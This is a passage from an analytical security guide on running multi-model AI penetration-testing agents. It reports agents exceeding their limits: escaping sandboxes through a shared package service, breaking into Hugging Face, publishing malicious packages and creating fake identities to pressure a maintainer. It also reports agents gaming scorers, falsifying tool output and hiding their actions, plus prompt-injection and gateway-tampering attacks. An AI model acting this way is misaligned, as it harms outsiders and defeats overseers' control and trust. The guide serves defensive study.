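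That reasoning doesn't extend to fallback between companies, because neither provider has judged the other's model. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a setting in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, that sends requests rejected on content-policy grounds to another provider. LiteLLM users can also write rules that detect a refusal in ordinary prose and treat it as a failed call. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to hundreds of models, requires customers to opt in to switching models. Once they do, any error can trigger the switch by default, including a moderation flag, according to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*.

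The switch to a fallback model isn't always obvious in the logs. After a fallback, Anthropic's service can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those responses lack the usual hand-off marker because no model refused those requests. An auditor who counts only markers will undercount the fallback model's work.

The firm's second rule should be that a refusal stops the task until a person has reviewed it. Errors such as outages can still trigger fallback to another approved model. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software, similarly lets a tester make a refusal fail the run with an explicit error, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Otherwise the run typically scores zero, which looks the same as a run in which the model tried and failed. The drawback of this setting is that the first refusal halts the entire evaluation unless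 the tester changes another option.

How much time the rule takes depends on how often models refuse authorised work, and the evidence is mixed. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no refusals in 400 runs across four providers when the instructions described an authorised test. The researchers ran no unauthorised version for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether that description prevented refusals. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), a provider's filter blocked a request to a model that was only judging the results of an attack, and the researchers had to leave an incomplete set of results out of their comparison. If the example firm saw five refusals per test and spent 15 minutes on each, it would need 250 hours of review a year. That is tolerable for a service that replaces 16,000 hours of manual work, provided somebody is available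 when a refusal occurs.

### Each provider sees part of the work

A model provider can judge only the requests it receives. One provider might receive a question about a login page and another might receive a request to repair a script, but neither sees the list of addresses where the agent will use the results. Attackers can also divide work deliberately to hide its purpose, as those behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did with their requests to Claude.

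The best-known experiment on combining models is now dated, but its design is still useful. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked for useful programs that contained a deliberate weakness. They used 100 programming tasks with three possible weaknesses each, making 300 cases. A strong model did the difficult, harmless part, and a weaker model that refused less often did the easy, harmful part. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases. Alone, Opus never succeeded and Llama succeeded in about 3%, even when it could split the task into steps.

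The gain depended heavily on which models were paired. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with Opus. These figures should not be used for present-day estimates, because GPT-4 graded all the programs, another model had generated the tasks, and current models are far more capable. The experiment still shows that testing each model separately can miss what a combination will do. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers and reaches the related conclusion that the software around a model supplies much of an offensive agent's power, and that the same model often refuses the task when asked directly.

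No provider sees all the requests and answers, so the firm should keep a complete record. The orchestrator can label every request with the client's test number, store all requests and answers together, and check the sequence as well as single messages. These checks can reveal that three requests that look harmless separately add up to an attack on a supplier. The combined record takes a lot of work to review and is an attractive target for theft. This rule also doesn't stop a malicious operator, who will not keep the record, so providers have to rely on their own monitoring in that case, with only partial information.

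### Client data reaches more companies

Every added provider may receive addresses, findings or passwords belonging to the firm's clients. A gateway adds another company, which can usually read all the traffic passing through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that prompts, answers, tool inputs and tool outputs are all readable at the gateway because it ends one encrypted connection and opens another.

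Fallback can enlarge the group of companies involved even when the model's name stays the same. By default, OpenRouter switches between companies that host the same model, but customers can restrict it to an approved list. OpenRouter warns that a shorter list leaves fewer options during an outage.

The approved-model rule should therefore cover companies and regions as well as models, with a separate list for each client if contracts differ. If the firm uses one host that is unavailable 1% of the time, it would lose about 1.7 hours of a week-long test. With two such hosts that failed independently, it would lose about one minute. Many clients would accept the longer interruption to avoid sharing details of their unrepaired weaknesses with another company.

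This rule conflicts with giving providers more context. Splitting the work among several providers limits what each learns about the client, but it also makes each less able to recognise misuse. The example firm already has a contract and a defined scope for each test, so it has good reason to limit disclosure and check the whole sequence itself.

### Hand-offs can carry hostile text and lose its source

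The reading model's summary can pass on planted instructions. It can also leave out the words "the server's greeting line claims", so the planning model receives the claim as fact.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) uses a poisoned document to show how planted instructions spread between agents. One agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had access to a command line, to act on it. Because the request came from the first agent, the second agent never dealt directly with the document's author. It ran the harmful command and returned the result. Shahriar and colleagues found that research benchmarks rarely cover messages between agents, so operators have little evidence about how often such attacks succeed against security-testing systems.

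Putting a person between the models may not make the system safer. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace et al., 2026) describes the older version of PentestGPT, which uses separate model sessions for planning, writing commands and interpreting output. In the paper's experiments, a human ran each command and returned the full output, but did not select actions or correct the model. Anyone assessing such a system should ask what the human is allowed to reject.

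Source information can also vanish when models share one conversation. XBOW alternates between two models and reports that each treats the other's messages as its own. Reasoning can be lost too. When LiteLLM falls back to another provider mid-conversation, it drops encrypted reasoning that the new provider can't read, though it keeps a readable summary in some cases. If the first model had concluded only in that reasoning that a server's reply looked like a trap, the second might have to discover that again.

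The orchestrator should preserve source labels through every hand-off. It should store each label separately from the text, where no model can rewrite it, and apply the label "from target" to anything a model produces after reading target output. A summary of the portal's reply then keeps that label, as does a plan based on the summary. Ordinary software can use the labels to enforce rules, such as refusing to add an address to the scope if the recommendation came from text labelled "from target". The labels don't stop a model from obeying planted text.

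The drawback of a single label is that it soon marks almost the entire context, because nearly everything in a penetration test eventually comes from the target. The firm can keep labels informative by recording which server and scan the data came from, and by passing facts in fixed fields such as address, port and software version. Fixed fields leave less room for planted instructions, but they discard odd details that a good tester might have noticed.

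### A new model makes old tests out of date

In August 2025, XBOW (2025) reported that replacing a pair of older models with GPT-5 raised its agent's pass rate on internal benchmarks from 55% to 79%. The new model also produced some false website vulnerabilities that XBOW's checking software, which had not changed, accepted as real. A better model can therefore make a previously adequate control fail by producing cases that the control can't judge correctly.

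The models a system uses can change without a decision by the operator. Anthropic's default fallback setting uses whichever model the company currently recommends for a type of refusal, and those recommendations can change. An operator can name the fallback models instead. A router that can choose any of 18 models for each of three roles also has 5,832 possible combinations, and an operator who tests one learns little about most of the others.

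Under the fourth rule, the firm retests after any model change before resuming client work. Changes include a new version, a new fallback model or a different assignment of roles. If each trial cost $168, the median model cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 12 trials would cost $2,016. The roughly 300 clean trials needed to put the upper limit on scope violations at 1% would cost $50,400, more than the firm's estimated model budget for a year of client tests. Shorter trials should cost much less, but the firm will still have to choose between frequent upgrades and strong evidence about each one. A reasonable compromise would be to run a small set of trials for every change and a larger set for models that choose targets or write exploits.

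### Weights, gateways, plugins and tool descriptions

Tampering with a component can make the system take the wrong action even when it uses the right model. The example firm's open-weight exploit model is one component that could be tampered with. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes altered models on public download sites that behave normally until a specific trigger appears. The firm can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's, which detects a changed download but not a model that was already harmful when published.

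Gateways are riskier because they can change each answer as it passes through them. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 paid gateways from online storefronts and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid gateway and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. Two used triggers that made them harder to detect.

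About 2% of the sampled intermediaries inserted code, but the sample didn't include established commercial gateways, so the figure can't be applied to them. Honestly run intermediaries can also become dangerous if they are poorly secured. When the researchers ran decoys with weak security, they collected 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and saw 401 sessions already running in a mode that lets the agent act without asking for approval.

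In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a gateway changes a model's answer. They assumed that the model provider was honest and used 400 handmade malicious changes, from crude replacements to ones in which the explanation matched the altered action. Without extra defences, four popular coding agents stopped none of the attacks. Lists of permitted actions and review by another model helped, but neither fully solved the problem, because both check an answer that the gateway may already have rewritten.

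A penetration-testing agent might do better or worse than these coding agents, but the gateway would have the same opportunity to tamper with its commands. It could replace an authorised scan with a destructive command against the same server, and a check of the address would not detect the change. It is safest to send sensitive tasks directly to the provider or to a model on the firm's own machines, but the firm then has to maintain several connections and loses the gateway's fallback and billing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the gateway inside protected hardware that can prove which software is running.

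Attackers can also compromise a reputable gateway through its suppliers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes and contained code to steal passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. LiteLLM believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. OSV's public vulnerability record, *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), gives the same route. Customers who used the official Docker image, a packaged copy with fixed versions of its components, were not affected.

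At the example firm, such a theft could expose every credential the gateway can reach, including passwords that clients supplied for testing. The firm should keep each component at a fixed version and wait before installing new releases. A seven-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions, but it would also delay urgent fixes for known flaws by a week, so a person needs authority to approve exceptions.

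Plugins need the same treatment, with extra attention to their descriptions. According to *MalTool* (2026), an attack through a tool marketplace requires that a user installs the tool, a model selects it, and its code does something harmful. Attackers can write names and descriptions that make installation and selection more likely. A description can also do harm on its own, because the model reads it when choosing a tool. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) reports attacks that hide instructions in descriptions, usage examples and other metadata.

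The firm has the most control over installation, so it should turn off automatic installation, have someone read each plugin's code and description, and repeat the review when either changes. Staff will get new tools more slowly, and plugins that do little but contain a lot of code may not be worth reviewing.

### One task with and without the rules

Suppose an intruder controls part of the client's portal and has changed a server's reply to indicate that an outdated service has moved to a new address, which belongs to a supplier outside the scope. The firm has set its exploit model as the fallback for its planning model.

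| Stage | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model summarises the reply | The summary states the new address as a fact | The orchestrator stores the address with the label "from target" |
| Planning model receives the task | It begins to plan a check of the supplier's server | It receives the same task, but the label stays attached |
| The provider's safety filter refuses | The router sends the request to the open-weight exploit model | The orchestrator stops the task and calls a reviewer |
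| Next action | The exploit model writes the check and the worker runs it | The reviewer sees where the address came from and rejects it |
| Record | A completed task, with a different model's name in the log | The refusal, the disputed address and the reviewer's decision |

The safety filter might not have refused the request, since checking an outdated service looks ordinary. The label would still let the orchestrator stop the task, provided the firm had told it never to accept a new target from labelled text. If both measures failed, a network filter outside the worker could block the traffic.

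The same rules will sometimes stop legitimate work. If the outdated service really is at an authorised address and the provider still refuses, a reviewer may need 15 minutes to approve the task and send it to the exploit model. If the client permits testing only between midnight and 6 a.m. and nobody is on duty, a refusal at 1 a.m. would block that task for the remaining five hours. The firm can pay for a night reviewer or let the agent continue with unrelated tasks until morning.

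## Failures that need no attacker

An agent can attack a supplier's server even if nobody has planted a false address, for example because it misread a scan or kept using an address that the client gave up last month. The example firm's template records the source of such a threat as "model error". That label covers both mistakes made while trying to follow instructions and cases where a model breaks its instructions because doing so helps to finish the task. The firm needs separate controls for the two, since checking whether an action worked won't catch a forbidden action that succeeded.

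### Mistakes between one stage and the next

Most of the evidence on ordinary mistakes comes from laboratory trials. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. Agents could handle separate stages of a test but often lost track of passwords, sessions and routes when moving to the next stage. They worked from outdated information or attributed facts to the wrong machine or account. They also took plausible output as proof that an action had worked, recovered poorly from failed actions, and passed their errors on to other tools and agents.

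PentestEval, a benchmark that the reviewers cite, measured the combined effect and found a 31% success rate across a whole test. Small, unrelated errors could produce that figure, since five stages that each succeed 79% of the time would all succeed about 31% of the time (0.79⁵). In that case, a better model for any one stage would help. But the reviewers attribute most failures in lateral movement, the step from one compromised machine to the next, to an outdated picture of the network. The agent's passwords or routes no longer matched, which a better exploit model would not fix.

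Agents can do better than the 31%. In a test on networks with several machines, the research system Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments, while the best of the systems it was compared with did so in three. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which would have been unlikely if it regularly lost track of what it was doing. But an agent needs only one working route to solve a cyber range, while a client's report has to be right about every server, including those where the agent found nothing.

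A lost session can easily produce a false "nothing found". Suppose the firm's agent logs in to the client's portal as a test customer to check whether one customer can read another's invoices. The login expires after 20 minutes, and the portal answers every later request with its login page. The reading model summarises 300 identical replies as "no invoices exposed", and the client is told the invoices are safe even though most of the check never took place. A small program could prevent this by checking, before and after each batch of requests, that it can still load a page only a logged-in customer can see.

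Invented weaknesses are easier to notice, but the client's engineers have to disprove them. If each of the firm's 200 reports had 20 findings and 5% of them were false, clients would receive 200 false findings a year. If each took three hours to disprove, that would be 600 hours of work. The reviewers don't think a model should judge whether its own actions succeeded. A separate checker is better, though XBOW found with GPT-5 that a new model can produce false findings that an unchanged checker accepts.

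The firm can deal with several other mistakes by keeping the relevant facts outside the models:

| Mistake | Example at the firm | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiled password | The agent tries a password from the client's test server on a supplier's system | The orchestrator stores each password with its source, owner, permitted target and expiry date, and refuses any other use |
| Wrong target | The agent scans an address that the hosting company has since given to another customer | A person confirms the list of addresses on the day, and a network filter enforces it |
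| Repeated action | The agent forgets three failed logins, starts again and locks a customer's account | The orchestrator counts attempts for each account and stops below the lockout limit |
| Forgotten change | The agent creates a test account and leaves it behind | The orchestrator records every change and checks that the agent has reversed it |

The first and last checks follow the reviewers' recommendations that testing systems restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy an agent modifies, and that evaluators measure how well the clean-up worked. An agent that has lost track of its earlier actions can't list all its changes, so the firm should take the list from the orchestrator's log.

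### Damage as a side effect

A scan can stop a service without exploiting any weakness. Suppose the client's portal can serve 200 requests a second and its customers use 120. One worker sending 50 requests a second does no harm, but two overload the portal. A limit on each worker would not prevent this, so the firm needs one limit on the total traffic to each client, enforced at a point that all the workers' traffic passes through. It should also stop a scan automatically when the portal's replies slow down. These safeguards make scanning slower, so some of the client's servers may go unchecked in the agreed testing week.

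On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's test agents used an internal software service so heavily that it became unavailable. Engineers investigating the outage discovered that the agents had also taken administrator control of the service.

Exploits are harder to limit than scans because a single attempt may crash a program or corrupt its data. The reviewers want evaluations to track account lockouts and service disruption as well as successful break-ins. An agent that breaks into every target but crashes one server in ten would score well on most benchmarks, though few clients would accept that much disruption. For critical systems, the firm can run the exploit against a copy or ask a named person at the client to approve the attempt.

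### How an OpenAI test became an attack on Hugging Face

Four days after that outage, agents in the same testing programme reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from it. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and describes how the test's design made them possible.

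The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret value, called a flag, from the target program. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent could use only one specified weakness and would fail if it took another route. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

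Many of the tasks had no permitted solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% are impossible with the specified weakness, and OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever answered correctly. Even 30% would be about 269 tasks, which is more than 198. One possible explanation for the gap is that models obtained some "correct" answers by a forbidden route. METR reports that OpenAI's scorer checked the flag but not how the agent had got it.

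OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky tool calls that OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

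Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet connection. But the containers could reach Artifactory, a service that stores software packages and fetches them from outside, and many used the same login for it. The agents therefore shared a component that could connect to the internet and hold text for other agents to read, even though OpenAI had meant them to work separately in most tests.

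Agents had started leaving notes for each other in Artifactory in May, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents later found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

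On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access by 8 July through a different flaw, and had a new message board the same day.

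METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 components of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

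Agents did not need the attack even to cheat, because they had already worked out how to calculate the flags and could have submitted them. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their method too, which it did not. METR concludes that agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records.

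The example firm might also ask its agent to prove access by returning a secret value from the client's server. The firm should generate that value at random for each server, so that the agent can't calculate it.

### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert inside OpenAI's network on 19 July started the investigation that connected the two events, and the companies matched the stolen credentials on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI had received several warnings by then, but its incident responders had not understood the significance of the message board.

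Agents can leave a lot behind. During the clean-up, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. An intruder could likewise use an account that a testing firm had forgotten on a client's server, as could the firm's own agent a year later.

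OpenAI's main technical lesson is that security shouldn't depend on any single barrier. It now runs high-risk model code in virtual machines, restricts network access separately at the sandbox and in the wider cluster, and blocks both direct and indirect routes to the internet. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they write before acting. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company made that judgement in hindsight, after studying the case in detail.

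Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason more.

This finding is a problem for penetration testers because breaking into a well-secured server is an impossible task. Agents may therefore be most inclined to look for a way round the rules when they test the clients with the best defences. The testing firm can't guarantee that a server has a way in, but it can set a budget for each server and accept "no way in found" as a successful result. It will then miss some weaknesses that a longer search would have found.

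METR's figures have limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they caught it making errors. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. The agents also falsified some tool output in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. An operator should therefore keep its record of events where the worker can't change it.

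### The AI Security Institute's 19 unsanctioned actions

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

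In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

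AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also arranged for the providers' cyber classifiers to be off, as in OpenAI's test. The instructions did not forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still acted outside the test.

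AISI found the problem when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, finer network controls, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It no longer grants internet access by default.

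Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. The firm would have the same problem if it ran 12 trials on one network without resetting it, because a single violation could cause several more.

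### Anthropic's models on the live internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April 2026. A wider search later brought the number of incidents to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

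The example firm could easily make the same mistake. A client might say that a test network is sealed off even though a contractor has connected it to the internet, and staff would then copy the false statement into the agent's instructions. Before starting the agent, the firm should try to reach an outside address from the worker and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

Two of the incidents involved wrong targets. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Virtualization Review (2026), and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four runs. Anthropic is most concerned about another case, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. SecurityWeek reports that 15 third parties installed it, including a security company that routinely runs new packages to look for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used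 them to get further into the company's systems.

Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet, and had said that publishing the package would then be a real attack. It decided that the setting was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for its secure connections and partly because the system clock showed 2026. A model's training data ends before its release, so the correct date can look fake to it. The firm can state the date and the nature of the network in the agent's instructions, but it should not rely on the agent to tell a test from the real world.

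Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of causing real harm. Anthropic calls the behaviour in these incidents misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercise, did not try to hide their actions and in some cases tried to stop the task. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

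Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

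The false tip was sent through a form that anyone could fill in, so no break-in was needed. A scope rule that covers scans and exploits but not messages would not prevent this kind of harm. At the example firm, an agent that found the portal's "contact us" page could send hundreds of false complaints to the client's staff without leaving the permitted address. The firm should list submitting forms and sending messages as separate methods in the scope, and block both unless the client has agreed to them.

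### Instructions, access, isolation and choice

The same four causes appear in these incidents in different combinations.

| Incident | Instructions | Access | Isolation | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Clear about the permitted method, but many tasks were impossible | A shared login to a service that could reach the internet | Failed through flaws in that service | Many agents recorded that the attack was out of scope and continued |
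| AISI, July | No ban on deceiving outsiders; some faulty prompts | Open internet, on purpose | Held | An agent invented identities and pressed a maintainer to approve its code |
| Anthropic's partner-built tests | Wrongly described the setting as a simulation | Open internet, by mistake | Misconfigured | Mythos 5 considered that the setting might be real and went ahead |
| Anthropic's October report | Restrictions applied in most cases | Live websites | Did not prevent the workarounds | Claude usually worked around the restriction instead of stopping |

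An operator controls the first three causes directly. AISI's agents reached strangers without breaking out of their sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, but a list of permitted download sites would probably have prevented most of the harm. OpenAI had withheld direct internet access, yet its agents got out through a service they needed for their work.

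The last column is harder to assess because it depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning. METR quotes an OpenAI agent that called the attack out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part. METR's scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did.

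### The argument over "rogue" agents

Virtualization Review ran a headline saying that Claude had gone rogue, and Scientific American presented the AISI incident as part of "a growing problem of control". McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, considers this the wrong lesson. He calls the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that the security fundamentals of the past 30 years still decide the outcome. The Next Web similarly attributes the Claude incidents to a faulty set-up rather than a model's decision to break out.

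Good evidence supports this view. The agents in the hacking tests were still trying to complete their assigned exercises, and none of the published accounts describes a model pursuing a separate aim. Impossible tasks dominated the discussion on OpenAI's message board. If this view is right, the remedy is better engineering, which means blocking network traffic by default, removing shared services, checking that tasks have a permitted solution, and watching runs as they happen.

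Those who put more weight on the model's behaviour can argue that a badly set goal doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's instructions named the only permitted method, and agents went to great lengths to get round that limit. AISI never asked for deception. Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found cases where a model broke out of its intended environment during training and was rewarded for the result. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

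If this diagnosis is right, developers need to stop rewarding such shortcuts, and operators need controls that examine behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI recommends having a second model review tool calls that need extra permissions. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only while the model writes down its intentions. OpenAI's agents reasoned openly about trying to deceive the scorer, but a later model might not.

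Much of the dispute is about whether a model with clear limits and a workable task would stay within those limits. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software from its coding product Codex could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its previous level. But some of AISI's agents went outside their task even though it was workable, and Mythos 5 continued after Anthropic had made the setting clearer. Better limits seem to make such behaviour much rarer without eliminating it.

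"Rogue" is therefore misleading if it means that the agents had adopted their own goals, but it fairly describes an agent that notes that it lacks permission and carries on, as METR's transcripts repeatedly show. The example firm should put containment first because a network filter works whatever the model's reasons for acting. However, the filter can't protect a database that the client has authorised the agent to attack, or the staff who read the portal's messages. To protect these, the firm has to rely on the model's behaviour, have a reviewer check each risky action, or leave the attack method that endangers them out of the test.

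### Rule-breaking rates and their limits

The choice of model can greatly affect how often an agent cheats. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two Gemini models come from the same company, so a provider's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat.

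The example firm cannot reliably estimate its yearly scope violations by multiplying these rates by its 200 tests a year, which would give fewer than two with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 126 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is wrong for several reasons, one of which is that Gray Swan measured cheating, which overlaps only partly with leaving the authorised scope. For example, an agent can cheat by faking a result without touching anyone else's system, and scanning a stranger's server by mistake is not cheating.

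A client's test is also much larger than a single run. If the agent split it into 50 tasks and had an independent 0.8% chance of breaking a rule in each, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. In practice the tasks would not be independent, because an agent that finds a shortcut can save it in shared memory for the next agent.

The set-up can matter as much as the model. The highest rate Gray Swan reports is about 78 times the lowest, and OpenAI's preliminary experiments found a more than hundredfold reduction from changing the instructions and software around its models. Results from real incidents vary even more. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's first search found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The two organisations counted different things under different conditions,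 and neither figure can be used to predict what will happen on a client's network.

The firm can still use the tracker to decide which models to try first. It should then run its own trials with the instructions, tools and permissions it uses for clients, and count blocked attempts to leave the scope as violations. Some trial servers should have no weakness the agent can find, because an agent that behaves well while succeeding may behave differently when stuck.

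## Attacks on the system by its target

Whoever controls a server can choose everything it sends to an agent that is testing it. The agent reads these responses as part of its ordinary work, so a hostile operator can use them to harm the tester.

### Why a hostile target is a normal case

Besides reading what the target sends, an agent may need to open an exposed backup file or run a program found on the server to learn what it does. Human testers do the same, but experienced ones become suspicious when a find is too convenient.

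According to *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a guide from PortSwigger, which makes web-testing tools, AI scanners often run inside the company's network and are logged in to the site, so an ordinary user can plant a comment on the target that leads the scanner to do things the user could not.

A friendly client may also have set traps such as honeypots, which are decoy systems with no real users, so any contact with them is suspicious. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates honeypots aimed at AI attackers to late 2024, when one research group built decoys that made agents reveal themselves and another built decoys that made agents sabotage their own work. The second design, Mantis, also has an active mode that leads the agent to compromise its operator's machine. *Say Shibboleth* classifies this as hacking back, which limits where defenders can use it.

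Traps are likely to become more common. *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS, passes on advice to use fake identities, passwords and systems liberally, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Pasquini and colleagues released a deception system, BlackSea, as open-source software. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies have compared systems that have such traps with equally well-secured systems that don't, so the traps' value to defenders is uncertain. An authorised tester can still be caught by a trap that the client's staff forgot to mention.

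If one client system in 100 contained something designed to harm a testing agent, the example firm, which runs 200 tests a year, would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of encountering at least one such system in a year.

### The CAI study of August 2025

In an early measurement of this danger, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025, *Cybersecurity AI*) pointed CAI, an open-source testing agent, at a web server whose pages contained planted instructions. They tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. In the one attack they describe step by step, they stopped the agent just before it ran the harmful command.

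The planted text worked because it looked like a weakness, and CAI's task was to find and exploit weaknesses. CAI had also wrapped the server's reply in a label with an instruction to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model interpreted the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

The researchers then added a container, filters on incoming pages, a check on files the agent writes, and a second AI model to look for manipulation. With these defences, none of 140 attack attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the defences stop the 14 variants the researchers already knew, but weak evidence that they would stop a new one. The researchers themselves call the protection fragile, since any new model ability may open another way in. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and benefits from a result that shows the problem is solved.

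The study is now mainly of historical interest because current models usually recognise such planted instructions. By June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues considered these attacks mostly ineffective and had stopped using them.

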